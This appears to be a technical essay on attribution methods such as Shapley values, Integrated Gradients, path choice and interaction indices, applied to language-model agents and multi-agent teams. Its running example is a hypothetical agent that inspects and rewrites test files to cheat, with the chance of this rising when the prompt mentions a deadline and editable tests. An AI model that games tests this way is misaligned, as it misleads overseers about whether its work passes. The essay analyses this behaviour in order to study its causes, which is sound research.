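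An operator deciding which roles to keep should therefore group agents by role, while one deciding which of the two email writers to dismiss needs to treat them as separate players. Similarly, if the operator can only block whole messages, the message is the right unit, and the Owen value can divide its share among its sentences to show which part had the effect. When the players are agents with their own duties, equal shares also assume that those agents deserve equal treatment, and the score alone is not enough to establish that.

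## Whether shares should depend on the path from baseline to input

The total change in the score depends only on the baseline and the input, but the individual shares usually also depend on the path between them. Similarly, a walker who climbs a hill gains the same height by every trail, but how much of it the walker gains while heading north or east depends on the trail. The two claims about attributions are easy to confuse because the proof that Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness uses a theorem about path independence, which applies only to the total.

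### Four routes to the same total

A passage is either in the prompt or not, so a path between the two cases needs a definition of partial presence. Let $a$ be the probability that the prompt contains passage A and $b$ the probability that it contains passage B, with independent draws for each. The average chance of cheating is then

$$f(a,b)=0.025+0.05a+0.075b+0.15ab,$$

which matches the running example at all four prompts. This function is called the multilinear extension of the score. A path moves $(a,b)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and each passage's share adds up the changes in $f$ that come from its own movement:

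$$\text{A's share}=\int(0.05+0.15b)\,da,\qquad \text{B's share}=\int(0.075+0.15a)\,db.$$

| Path | A's share | B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A, then B | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Add B, then A | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| Straight line, $a=b=t$ | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| Curve, $a=t$ and $b=t^2$ | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.275 |

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that when the score is the product of two variables, one share is the area under the path and the other is the area above it. If $U$ is the area under the path in a square with $a$ along the bottom, A's share in the running example is $0.05+0.15U$ and B's is $0.225-0.15U$. The straight line has $U=1/2$ and the curve has $U=1/3$. The speed of travel along the path doesn't affect the shares.

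Sun and Sundararajan give the general rule for two players. A player's shares along two paths differ by the integral of the mixed partial derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial a\,\partial b$ over the region between the paths. This derivative measures how much one player's effect changes as the other player's value changes, and in the running example it is 0.15 everywhere. The two paths that add one passage at a time enclose the whole unit square, so each passage's share differs by 0.15 between them.

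For a multilinear score, Sun and Sundararajan also prove that any path that never doubles back gives the same shares as a weighted average over the orders in which players can be added. The curve in the table gives weight 2/3 to adding A first and 1/3 to adding B first. So when each player is either present or absent, choosing a path means choosing the weight of each order.

### When the path makes no difference

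The shares are the same along every path only if the score is a sum of functions that each depend on only one player.

Suppose that the score $f$ has continuous second derivatives and that every player changes between baseline and input. Take a small rectangle in which only players $i$ and $j$ vary, from $x_i$ to $x_i+h$ and from $x_j$ to $x_j+k$. Two paths can coincide everywhere except at this rectangle, where one moves $i$ first and the other moves $j$ first. The difference between player $j$'s shares along the two paths is

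$$\bigl[f(x_i+h,x_j+k)-f(x_i+h,x_j)\bigr]-\bigl[f(x_i,x_j+k)-f(x_i,x_j)\bigr],$$

which equals the integral of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$ over the rectangle. If the shares never differ, this integral is zero for every rectangle, so the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ then depends on $x_i$ alone, and $f$ must have the form $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$. Conversely, if $f$ has this form, player $i$ gets $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x'_i)$ along every path.

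The finite version needs no calculus. For any group $S$ that excludes player $i$, some order has exactly the members of $S$ arriving before $i$, and $i$'s share in that order is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. If the share is the same in every order, this marginal contribution must be a constant $c_i$, whatever the group. Adding the players one at a time then gives

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}c_i.$$

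The converse is immediate, because a player with a constant marginal contribution receives it in every order.

Whether the shares depend on the path is a property of the score, so no choice of attribution method can remove the dependence. Requiring path independence would exclude every model in which one player's effect depends on another, including the small agent in the running example. Sun and Sundararajan show that when a score does give path-independent shares, every complete method that satisfies additivity and dummy gives the same shares.

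Changing the score can remove the dependence on the path. For the logarithm of the chance of cheating, A's share is $\log 3$ and B's is $\log 4$ along every path. But these numbers do not determine how to divide the rise of 0.275 in the probability itself. The change also works only if each passage affects a different decision. If the deadline changed how the agent responded to passage B at step 1, the logarithm would generally not be a sum of one term per passage either.

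### What the axioms say about paths

If the shares have to depend on a path, the axioms might at least narrow down which one. The main result comes from economics, where Friedman proved that any additive cost-sharing method that satisfies the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many. The weights may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on the cost function.

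Sundararajan and colleagues applied Friedman's theorem to neural networks in 2017 and concluded that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not transfer directly to networks. Friedman assumed that costs start from zero, vary smoothly and never fall when somebody demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that Friedman's assumptions exclude.

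For example, suppose an analyst follows a path that doubles back, adding B, adding A, removing B, removing A, and then adding B and A again. If A and B are each credited with the changes in the chance of cheating when they are added or removed, A gets $0.2-0.05+0.2=0.35$ and B gets $0.075-0.225+0.075=-0.075$. The shares still total 0.275, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But B has a negative share even though adding it raises the chance of cheating with or without A, which could not happen with an average of paths that only move forwards.

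Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative if the score never falls as players move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. For smooth scores, completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom together permit only averages of paths that never double back. In outline, the proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the score increase in every player, applies Friedman's theorem to the result, and then uses linearity to subtract the added function. The paper left open whether the original four axioms also permit methods that are not built from paths.

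The new axiom is a reasonable requirement for attributing an agent's behaviour. It would be hard to explain to a developer why a passage that can only encourage cheating had a negative share.

### Is the straight line the only fair path?

The 2017 paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a gap in this argument. Symmetry applies only to players with equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so it does not constrain the path when players change by different amounts.

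Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a compact counterexample for two variables between 0 and 1. Each variable follows

$$\gamma_i(t)=x'_i+(x_i-x'_i)\,t^{(x_i-x'_i)^2}.$$

If both variables change by the same amount, the exponents match and the path is straight; otherwise it bends. For the score $x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,\tfrac12)$, this path attributes 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, whereas Integrated Gradients attributes 0.25 to each, although both methods satisfy symmetry.

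Strengthening symmetry does not help much. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that if two players exchange their values, they also exchange their shares. A method can meet this condition by taking a detour for one particular baseline and input, the mirror-image detour for the mirror-image case, and the straight path everywhere else. The axioms do not relate the path for one input to the path for another.

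Affine scale invariance provides that connection by requiring the shares to stay the same when an analyst changes a variable's units or zero point, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every variable differs between baseline and input, suitable units and zero points turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones, so the same path shape must apply to every such pair. Symmetry then requires that shape to be the diagonal. The counterexample violates affine scale invariance because its exponent depends on the units.

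Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several results of this kind:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods, smooth scores | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |

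Proportionality requires each player's share to be proportional to its value when the score depends only on the sum of the players' values and the baseline is zero. For example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ equals 64 at the input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients splits this into 16 and 48, as the axiom requires, while the Shapley value splits it into 19 and 45. Symmetric monotonicity compares two players, possibly in different scores. If the slope of one score with respect to player $i$'s value is never greater than the slope of the other with respect to player $j$'s value, then $i$'s share per unit of change can't be larger than $j$'s.

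These theorems are sound, but the extra axioms are less compelling than the original ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors in a common fund than for a model's inputs.

Much of the dispute does not arise when the players are passages of a prompt. Each passage goes from 0 to 1, so all players change by the same amount, and symmetry requires a single path to be the diagonal. If the score is the multilinear extension, averaging over several paths is equivalent to weighting the orders in which passages are added, and the only symmetric result is the Shapley value. The gap in the 2017 argument matters for players that vary continuously and by different amounts, such as the coordinates of a token's embedding.

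### When Integrated Gradients and Shapley disagree

Suppose an agent writes reports that each need one data set and one chart. With $x_1$ data sets and $x_2$ charts, it can finish $\min(x_1,x_2)$ reports. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare the two methods, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$.

Integrated Gradients increases both supplies in proportion, so there are always three times as many charts as data sets. The data sets are the bottleneck along the whole path and get the whole share of 1. The Shapley value adds each supply all at once. Whichever comes second makes the report possible, so averaging over the two orders gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

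The better choice depends on the question. Someone who wants to increase the agent's output should look at the bottleneck, since a fourth chart would achieve nothing. Someone who asks what the finished report required should count both. In this example, however, the Integrated Gradients shares can jump after a small change in the input. At $(1,1.01)$ the method gives everything to the data sets, and at $(1.01,1)$ it gives everything to the charts. At $(1,1)$ it is undefined, because the function has a crease along the whole path and so no gradient there. The Shapley value is 1/2 each in all three cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that creases of the kind common in neural networks can make Integrated Gradients oversensitive to small changes in the input, whereas a score with a well-behaved gradient limits how fast the shares can change.

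The size of the steps explains the disagreement. If we divide each supply in the original example into $N$ equal portions and add all the portions in random order, $N=1$ gives the Shapley value, and the data sets get 1/2. They get 2/3 with $N=2$ and 3/4 with $N=3$. As Sun and Sundararajan observe, random walks concentrate around the diagonal as the grid gets finer, so for well-behaved scores the average share approaches the straight line's share. They also prove that the two methods agree for every baseline and input only when the score is a multilinear function plus a sum of one-player functions.

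### Does time choose the path?

The steps of a run already have an order. The telescoping identity follows it, changing each step from undecided to decided while the later steps remain open. The analyst therefore doesn't have to invent an order, though the run's order may not be fair.

The passages of a prompt have no such order, because the model has the whole prompt before it generates its first token. One could order them by position in the text, which gives A 0.05 and B 0.225 if A is above B. But moving B above A would then change the shares even if the agent behaved exactly as before. One could instead order them by when they take effect. B influences step 1 and A influences step 3, so B would come first and get 0.075, and A would get 0.2. Both rules are based on time, but they rank the passages in opposite ways.

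Sometimes time does order the instructions. If a user sends a second message after the agent has already acted on the first, the second message can't have influenced the earlier actions. The history of the prompt can matter too. Suppose a developer added passage B last week to a prompt that already contained A, and the rate of cheating rose from 0.075 to 0.3. In a review of that edit, B's share should be the full increase of 0.225. Without such a history, the average over both orders is a sensible default, ideally reported with the range of each share across the orders, which is 0.05 to 0.2 for A and 0.075 to 0.225 for B.

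### Points on the path that are not text

When people apply Integrated Gradients to a language model, the path runs through embedding space. A point halfway between a word's vector and the zero vector usually corresponds to no token, so no user could type it. The shares still depend on how the model responds at such points.

A second score for the running example shows how much this can matter:

$$g(a,b)=0.025+0.05a+0.075b+0.15ab^2.$$

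The function $g$ agrees with $f$ on all four prompts, since $b$ and $b^2$ are equal when $b$ is 0 or 1. The straight-line path gives shares of 0.125 and 0.15 for $f$, but 0.1 and 0.175 for $g$. Implementation invariance formally holds, because $f$ and $g$ are different functions of $a$ and $b$. But two models that behaved identically on every possible text could still receive different attributions. The Shapley value is the same for both because it uses only the four real prompts.

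Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to the Shapley value, because it uses combinations of input and baseline that may look unlike anything in the training data. This criticism is fair for images, but for text it applies more strongly to the straight-line path, since removing one passage from a prompt usually leaves an ordinary prompt.

Discretized Integrated Gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, bends the path so that its intermediate points lie close to the vectors of real words. A path that passed exactly through those vectors would rarely move every coordinate in one direction, so it would lose the guarantee of non-decreasing positivity. Sequential variants move one word at a time from its baseline to its actual value and leave the others unchanged. Each word's share is then the effect of restoring that word alone, so the shares need not add up to the total,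 just as with separate removals.

The model's gradients can also determine the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses them this way to reduce noise in image attributions, and proves that the method preserves symmetry, in that interchangeable variables with equal starting and final values stay equal along the whole path. However, the method is not linear. Two scores generally lead to different paths, so the shares for their sum need not equal the sum of their shares.

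### A separate path at every step

Diffusion language models add another notion of time, because they fill in masked text over a series of denoising steps. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) gives a method for tracking the prompt's influence across these steps.

At a chosen denoising step $t$ and layer of the network, they run the model twice on the same partly written text, once with the prompt and once with the prompt masked. This gives two sets of activations, the numbers that the layer passes on to the next one. The method integrates the gradient along the straight line between them. The usual score $F_t$ is the log-probability of the tokens that the model has filled in so far. If $X_t$ is the partly written text and $C$ the prompt, the shares at each layer and step sum to

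$$F_t(X_t,C)-F_t(X_t,\varnothing).$$

Aswal and Hudelot tested the method on DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of facts to choose between two answers. The facts on the correct chain received a similar proportion of the supporting attribution in 286 successes and 69 failures, which suggests that relying on the wrong facts did not cause the failures. In another task, the model filled in a story's missing sentence. Heavier reliance on the surrounding sentences was associated with better results, but only late in denoising. Aswal and Hudelot present such findings as hypotheses to test by intervening on the model.

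The sums were accurate to within 0.8 per cent in a check of 72 combinations of layer and step, all from one run. That check used 1,000 points along each path, whereas the main analyses used 12. The paper also repeats the claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry. The method does preserve symmetry, but other paths can too when activations change by different amounts, as they do here.

A decline in the prompt's share with depth is partly a result of the method's design. At deeper layers, some of the prompt's influence has already moved into the activations at the generated positions, so those positions receive part of the total. Near the last layer, the prompt's own positions must receive almost nothing, because the model computes its output from the generated positions.

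Each path also starts and ends within one denoising step, with the partly written text held fixed. If the prompt led the model to choose a word at step 5, that word is present at both ends of the path at step 20, so the prompt gets no credit at step 20 for putting it there. The shares at a given step measure the prompt's direct influence at that step, and adding them over all steps would not give its effect on the finished text.

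## Effects that belong to no single step

The shares of passages A and B depend on the path because part of the rise in cheating requires both passages. The deadline in A raises the chance of cheating by 0.05 on its own, and the mention of editable tests in B raises it by 0.075 on its own. Together they raise it by 0.275, so the remaining 0.15 requires both. The Shapley value gives each passage half of this 0.15. An analyst could instead list it as an effect of the pair.

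Such effects are common in language. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) studied a model that rates film reviews as positive or negative. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each counted against the film, but their joint effect was strongly positive.

### Harsanyi dividends

The part of a score that a group produces only as a whole is its Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. For a group $S$ it is

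$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

Mathematicians call the same quantity the Möbius transform of $v$. The alternating signs subtract everything that the smaller groups inside $S$ already produce. For the two passages the dividend is

$$0.3-0.075-0.1+0.025=0.15,$$

which is more than half of the 0.275 to be shared.

The dividends of all the groups inside $S$, including the empty group, add up to the score $v(S)$. With both passages the sum is $0.025+0.05+0.075+0.15=0.3$. A positive dividend means the players do more together than separately. A negative one usually means they can replace each other. For example, if two independent attempts at a task each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.51. The dividend of the pair is $0.51-0.6=-0.09$, because both attempts succeed in 9 per cent of cases and one success would have been enough.

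Every score is therefore a sum of all-or-nothing scores weighted by the dividends. Each all-or-nothing score is 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. If a method satisfies linearity, its rule for dividing these simple scores determines how it divides every other score. Completeness, symmetry and dummy require each simple score to be split equally among the members of its group, which gives the Shapley value. Passage A gets its own 0.05 plus half of the shared 0.15, for a total of 0.125.

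### The size of an interaction depends on the scale

The interaction disappears when effects are measured by the logarithm of the chance of cheating, because the passages' separate effects of $\log 3$ and $\log 4$ add up to the joint effect of $\log 12$. On other scales, the same four prompts give a different interaction.

| Score | Total change | Part due to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheating | 0.275 | 0.15 |
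| Logarithm of that chance | 2.48 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the odds of cheating | 2.82 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the chance of *not* cheating | −0.33 | −0.20 |

The second and fourth rows use the same kind of scale and differ only in whether the analyst counts cheating or good behaviour. The passages multiply the chance of cheating by independent factors, but this is not true of the chance of good behaviour.

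Plain probability is the right scale for someone who bears the consequences of each incident. In 1,000 runs, the agent cheats about 25 times with neither passage, 75 with A alone, 100 with B alone and 300 with both. About 150 of those 300 incidents need the combination. A logarithmic scale is better for checking whether B's relative effect changes when A is present. Here it does not, because B quadruples the rate with or without A.

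The zero can occur whether the passages act on separate decisions or on the same one. They act on separate decisions in the original agent. The second agent described earlier, which always inspects the test file, has the same four chances of cheating and so the same zero, but in that agent both passages act on the final decision.

Rescaling cannot remove every interaction. If each of two passages moves the score in a consistent direction, whether or not the other is present, some rescaling that preserves the order of the four scores will make their effects add up. But passage C, from an earlier example, raises the chance of cheating when A is absent and lowers it when A is present, and no order-preserving rescaling can remove that reversal. A report of an interaction should therefore state the scale and whether any player's effect changes direction.

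### Three interaction indices

With $n$ players there are $2^n-1$ dividends, not counting the empty group. An interaction index covers only groups up to a chosen size, usually pairs, and counts the dividends of larger groups toward the smaller ones. Three indices do this in different ways, but all keep linearity, symmetry and a version of dummy in which a player that never matters has no interactions.

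The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, assigns each single player its Shapley value. The value for a pair is one player's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. A dividend that belongs to $t$ players adds $1/(t-1)$ of its amount to the value of every pair among them. The index does not satisfy completeness, because the single players' Shapley values already sum to the total before the pair values are added.

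Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) restored completeness in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. When the list stops at pairs, each single player gets only its own dividend, and each larger group's dividend is split equally among the pairs inside it. They proved that this is the only index that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry, dummy and a further axiom that prevents groups below the maximum size from receiving any part of a larger group's dividend.

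Tsai and colleagues object that this axiom puts too much into the largest groups on the list. Their index, Faith-Shap, instead chooses the numbers $E_T$ that come closest to reproducing the score of every group:

$$\min_E\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le \ell}E_T\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the largest group size on the list. The weights $\mu(S)$ are those that give the ordinary Shapley value when $\ell = 1$, and the fit must be exact for the empty and full groups. Faith-Shap is therefore complete, and it is the only index of this best-fit type that satisfies all four standard axioms.

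For the two passages alone, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 0.05 to A, 0.075 to B and 0.15 to the pair. The Shapley interaction index also gives 0.15 to the pair, but gives 0.125 to A and 0.15 to B. Its values total 0.425 because the index counts the joint effect twice.

The indices differ more when the unlocked file is a third player, with a locked file as its baseline. The agent never cheats if the file is locked. If it is unlocked, the agent cheats with probability 0.05 with neither passage, 0.15 with only A, 0.2 with only B, and 0.6 with both. The dividends are 0.05 for the file, 0.1 for the file with A, 0.15 for the file with B, and 0.3 for all three. An index that stops at pairs has to assign this last 0.3 to individual players or pairs.

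| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.15 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Passage B | 0.175 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Unlocked file | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A with B | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| A with the file | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B with the file | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Faith-Shap gives both passages negative numbers, although neither ever makes cheating less likely. These numbers are terms in an approximation and make sense only when added together. The sum of the entries for any group estimates that group's score, with an error of 0.05 for each of the six partial groups. The same sums for Shapley-Taylor are exact for single players and 0.1 too high for each pair. Faith-Shap is a good choice for predicting what other combinations would do, but its −0.05 for the deadline would mislead a reader.

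The standard axioms do not determine whether an outcome is individual or joint. In the parliament described earlier, any two of the three parties can pass a law. Shapley-Taylor gives each party 0 and each pair 1/3, while Faith-Shap gives each party 1/3 and each pair 0. Both lists are complete and treat the parties alike. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote to be entirely a matter of interaction, and they criticize the Shapley interaction index for also giving each pair 0. The index gives 0 because it averages two opposite effects. Two parties need each other when the third is absent, but either can replace the other when the third is present.

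Even the sign of an interaction can depend on which index is used. Tsai and colleagues describe eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, but each pair subtracts 0.1 on average by failing to cooperate. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to these values. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, so it has to give each pair +0.1 to reach the total. The pair values alone would wrongly suggest that these people work well together.

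### The cost of measuring interactions

The average solution in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The full list of dividends would have about $2\times10^{43}$ entries. Even measuring each pair only once, by removing it from the otherwise complete text, would take 10,441 different scores. At 100 rollouts per score, one solution would need over a million rollouts.

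Each interaction also needs more data than a single effect, because it combines four estimates instead of two. In the running example, an interaction of 0.15 equals two standard errors with about 70 rollouts for each of the four prompts. The effect of removing passage B equals two standard errors with about 22 rollouts for each of two prompts.

Approximations can reduce the number of scores needed. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) measure the score for a sample of groups, fit decision trees to the results and compute the trees' interactions exactly. They can then reuse the sample to correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, the method had a lower error than the best earlier methods, and it can handle thousands of players. The correction is less dependable for interactions among more players. For interactions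 among up to $k$ of $n$ players, the bound on its variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of sampled groups, and they recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players. For an agent, each sampled score also needs its own rollouts, which adds noise.

Most interactions may be negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the interactions it measured in language models were close to zero. If only $K$ interactions matter, one algorithm it describes finds them with effort that grows as $nK\log n$ instead of $2^n$. Fewer interactions might be negligible in long agent runs, because a step that makes many later steps possible interacts with all of them.

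### Early and late parts of a run

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured interactions over time in a simulated robot. The robot carried out 30 tasks, and its model received two camera views, the robot's position and a written instruction. Kim and Park divided a successful run of each task into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a player, such as the wrist camera during the second phase. To remove an input, they replaced a camera view or the position with an average, and the instruction with empty text. They then reran the whole task, so the robot had to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

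The strongest interactions were selected in one set of runs and measured again in another. In the second set, the average interaction in the chance of success was 0.182 for the 52 positive pairs, −0.066 for the 38 negative pairs and 0.006 for the 60 control pairs. The positive interactions are therefore well established. An early input often made a later one more useful.

The evidence on redundancy is weaker. In the first set, about 31 per cent of pairs had a negative interaction, meaning that the later input added more to the chance of success when the early input was missing. Among these pairs, it added an average of 0.082 when the early input was missing and 0.025 when it was present. Kim and Park emphasise this 3.3-fold increase, but some increase was guaranteed because they had selected the pairs for having a negative interaction. The strongest negative pairs should have shown a difference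 far above the average of 0.057, but they reached only 0.066 when measured again, which suggests that chance had exaggerated many of the original figures.

Among the redundant pairs of robot inputs that Kim and Park could test, the later input compensated for the loss of the earlier one in 81 per cent of cases, and in 62.5 per cent it did so without bringing the arm back towards its original path. For a language model too, similarity to the original text may be a poor measure of whether a later step compensated for the loss of an earlier one.

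### What linearity can add up

Linearity suits an agent that collects rewards as it goes. Beechey and colleagues, like most researchers in reinforcement learning, define the return as

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. An analyst can divide each reward separately and add the results.

Suppose each case of cheating costs an operator 10 units and each inspection of the test file costs 1. Passage B raises the chance of an inspection by 0.6, and passage A does not affect that chance. A's share of the expected cost is $10\times0.125=1.25$, and B's is $10\times0.15+0.6=2.1$. The shares total 3.35, the amount the two passages together add to the expected cost.

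Many agent tasks give only one reward, so they have no such sum to which linearity could apply. In the setting of *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment returns 0 or 1 after the final turn and nothing before it. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) describes many real-world tasks in the same way.

The chance of a pass-or-fail outcome is often a product instead. In the running example, B gets 0.6 of the rise in the chance of inspecting and A gets nothing. For the chance of cheating once the file is open, A gets 0.5 and B gets nothing. The overall chance of cheating is half the product of these two chances. The interaction comes from this product, and linearity doesn't determine how to combine the two lists of shares into shares of the product.

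The telescoping identity turns a single outcome into a sum over steps, but the changes after the start average to zero over many runs. If we apply linearity to these averages, each passage's whole share goes to the starting chance. This is correct, but it does not show at which step the passage took effect.

Linearity remains useful for combining outcomes. If a run can count as at most one kind of cheating, the chance of any cheating is the sum of the chances of each kind, and the shares add up in the same way. Because of linearity, an analyst can also average the shares over many tasks to get the shares of the average score.

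### Effects carried by later steps

An action can change the environment directly, and it can also change what the agents do next. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these two kinds of effect, as they did for the clinician's decision in the sepsis case.

Let $Y(e,d)$ be the expected outcome of the run. Here $e$ is 1 if the environment responds to the alternative action and 0 if it responds to the original one. Likewise, $d$ is 1 if the later decisions are those the agents would make after the alternative action and 0 if they are the recorded ones. Three effects follow:

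- the *total effect*, $Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)$;
- the *effect through later decisions*, $Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)$;
- the *effect through states*, $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$.

Measuring $Y(0,1)$ requires an artificial experiment in which the original treatment stays in place, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have acted after the alternative treatment.

The two partial effects need not add up to the total. The difference is

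$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)-Y(1,0)+Y(0,0),$$

which is the Harsanyi dividend of a pair whose members are the two routes. The partial effects add up only if the routes do not interact.

In the running example, the steps interact completely. If the agent had not inspected the test file, it would not have tried to rewrite the tests, and any attempt would have failed because the rules require an inspection first. The table gives the score for the run in which the agent inspected the file and cheated.

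| | Later decisions as recorded | Later decisions as they would be without an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Environment as recorded | 1 | 0 |
| Environment as it would be without an inspection | 0 | 0 |

Each route on its own has an effect of −1, and the two together also have an effect of −1. The partial effects sum to −2, so the interaction is +1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues get an exact sum by measuring the effect through states in reverse. They define the *reverse state-specific effect* as $Y(0,1)-Y(1,1)$. It starts from the run in which everything has changed and restores the environment's response to the original action, while the later decisions stay changed. Then

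$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{later decisions}}-\underbrace{\bigl[Y(0,1)-Y(1,1)\bigr]}_{\text{reversed state effect}}.$$

The term $Y(0,1)$ cancels. In the sepsis case, the effect through later decisions is 0.374, or 45.6 per cent of the total. Subtracting the reversed state effect of −0.446 contributes the other 54.4 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the formula to Judea Pearl's similar division of an effect into direct and indirect parts.

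The reversal amounts to a choice of order. The formula changes the later decisions first, so the whole interaction counts towards the environment's part. If it changed the environment first, the interaction would count towards the later decisions. In the running example, the published formula attributes −1 to the agent's later decisions and 0 to the environment, and the opposite order swaps these values. Someone who saw only one result would think that one of the routes did not matter, although either is enough to prevent the cheating. Averaging over the two orders, which Triantafyllou and colleagues do only among the agents, would give −0.5 to each.

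### Agents directed by a language model

In one experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model planner assigns two trained agents coloured objects to collect and places on a grid to deliver them. Some cells carry a random penalty, which is much smaller for an agent holding an object of the matching colour. In the recorded run, both agents took pink objects. The researchers then made the second agent take a green one against the planner's instruction. The planner sent that agent to the green delivery point, and the first agent carried on as before.

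The effects through decisions and through states, measured separately, did not add up to the total effect, but the formula with the reversed term matched it. The second agent received all the credit for the effect through later decisions, and the first agent received none because its behaviour had not changed. The planner had changed its instruction, but it also received none because it could not act on the grid itself.

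In a second version, they changed the planner's instruction so that it told the agent to take the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now ran through the second agent's later decisions. The effect through states was zero because an instruction does not move anything on the grid.

The planner's zero shows that this method can mislead when applied to teams in which one model directs others. When the method lets the second agent respond, it uses the actions that agent would have taken after hearing the planner's new instruction, so changing the planner's own action as well makes no further difference. A model that works only by giving orders will therefore always get a zero share of the effect through later decisions, even if the other agents do nothing without its orders. Giving credit to the links between agents, as Shapley Flow does, would show the planner's part.

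In a larger test on the sepsis simulator, Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the effects through the clinician alone and through the AI alone differed from the effect through both by up to 95 per cent. The Shapley value removed this gap. It also attributed less of the effect to the clinician as the simulated clinician's trust in the AI increased, and none when the clinician accepted every recommendation. These results depend on an assumption about the random draws, but they looked similar under five other versions of it.

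### Separate entries or individual shares

Individual shares can hide redundancy. Suppose an agent cheats in 30 per cent of runs without warnings, and either of two warnings is enough to stop it completely. With both warnings in the prompt, the Shapley value gives each a share of −0.15, but deleting just one would leave the rate of cheating at zero, not raise it by 15 points. The dividends show this redundancy because they are −0.3 for each warning and +0.3 for the pair, so the pair's dividend cancels the effect of adding a second warning.

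When there are only a few players, the simplest report is the list of scores. In the running example, the four probabilities of cheating take up less space than an explanation of any index, and a reader can work out the effect of every possible edit from them. Shapley shares cannot replace the scores, because many different sets of scores lead to the same shares.

A list of 10,296 pairs is too long to be useful, so shares are a reasonable summary of a long run. The analyst can also report the few largest interactions, after measuring them again on new rollouts, because chance inflates the largest figures in any long list. If the shares are Shapley values, they already include the interactions, so the analyst should warn readers not to add the two together. Kim and Park list both, which is sensible as long as readers treat them as two descriptions of the same effect.

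The choice of index matters less for a pair an analyst has a reason to examine, such as an instruction and the tool it mentions. Four scores, taken with the rest of the prompt unchanged, are enough to describe how the two work together in that prompt. When splitting an effect between later decisions and the environment, the analyst should report the results for both orders. Either order will do if the results are close, but the interaction is the main finding if they are as far apart as in the running example.

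## What complete attributions cannot tell you about behaviour

Many different sets of scores lead to the same Shapley shares, so a developer who sees only the shares can't always tell whether deleting a passage will make an agent cheat less or more. Suppose another agent cheats with probability 0.025 if neither passage is in the prompt, 0.4 with A only, 0.425 with B only and 0.3 with both. Its Shapley shares are 0.125 for A and 0.15 for B, the same as for the original agent. Deleting passage A lowers the original agent's rate of cheating from 0.3 to 0.1, but it raises this agent's rate from 0.3 to 0.425.

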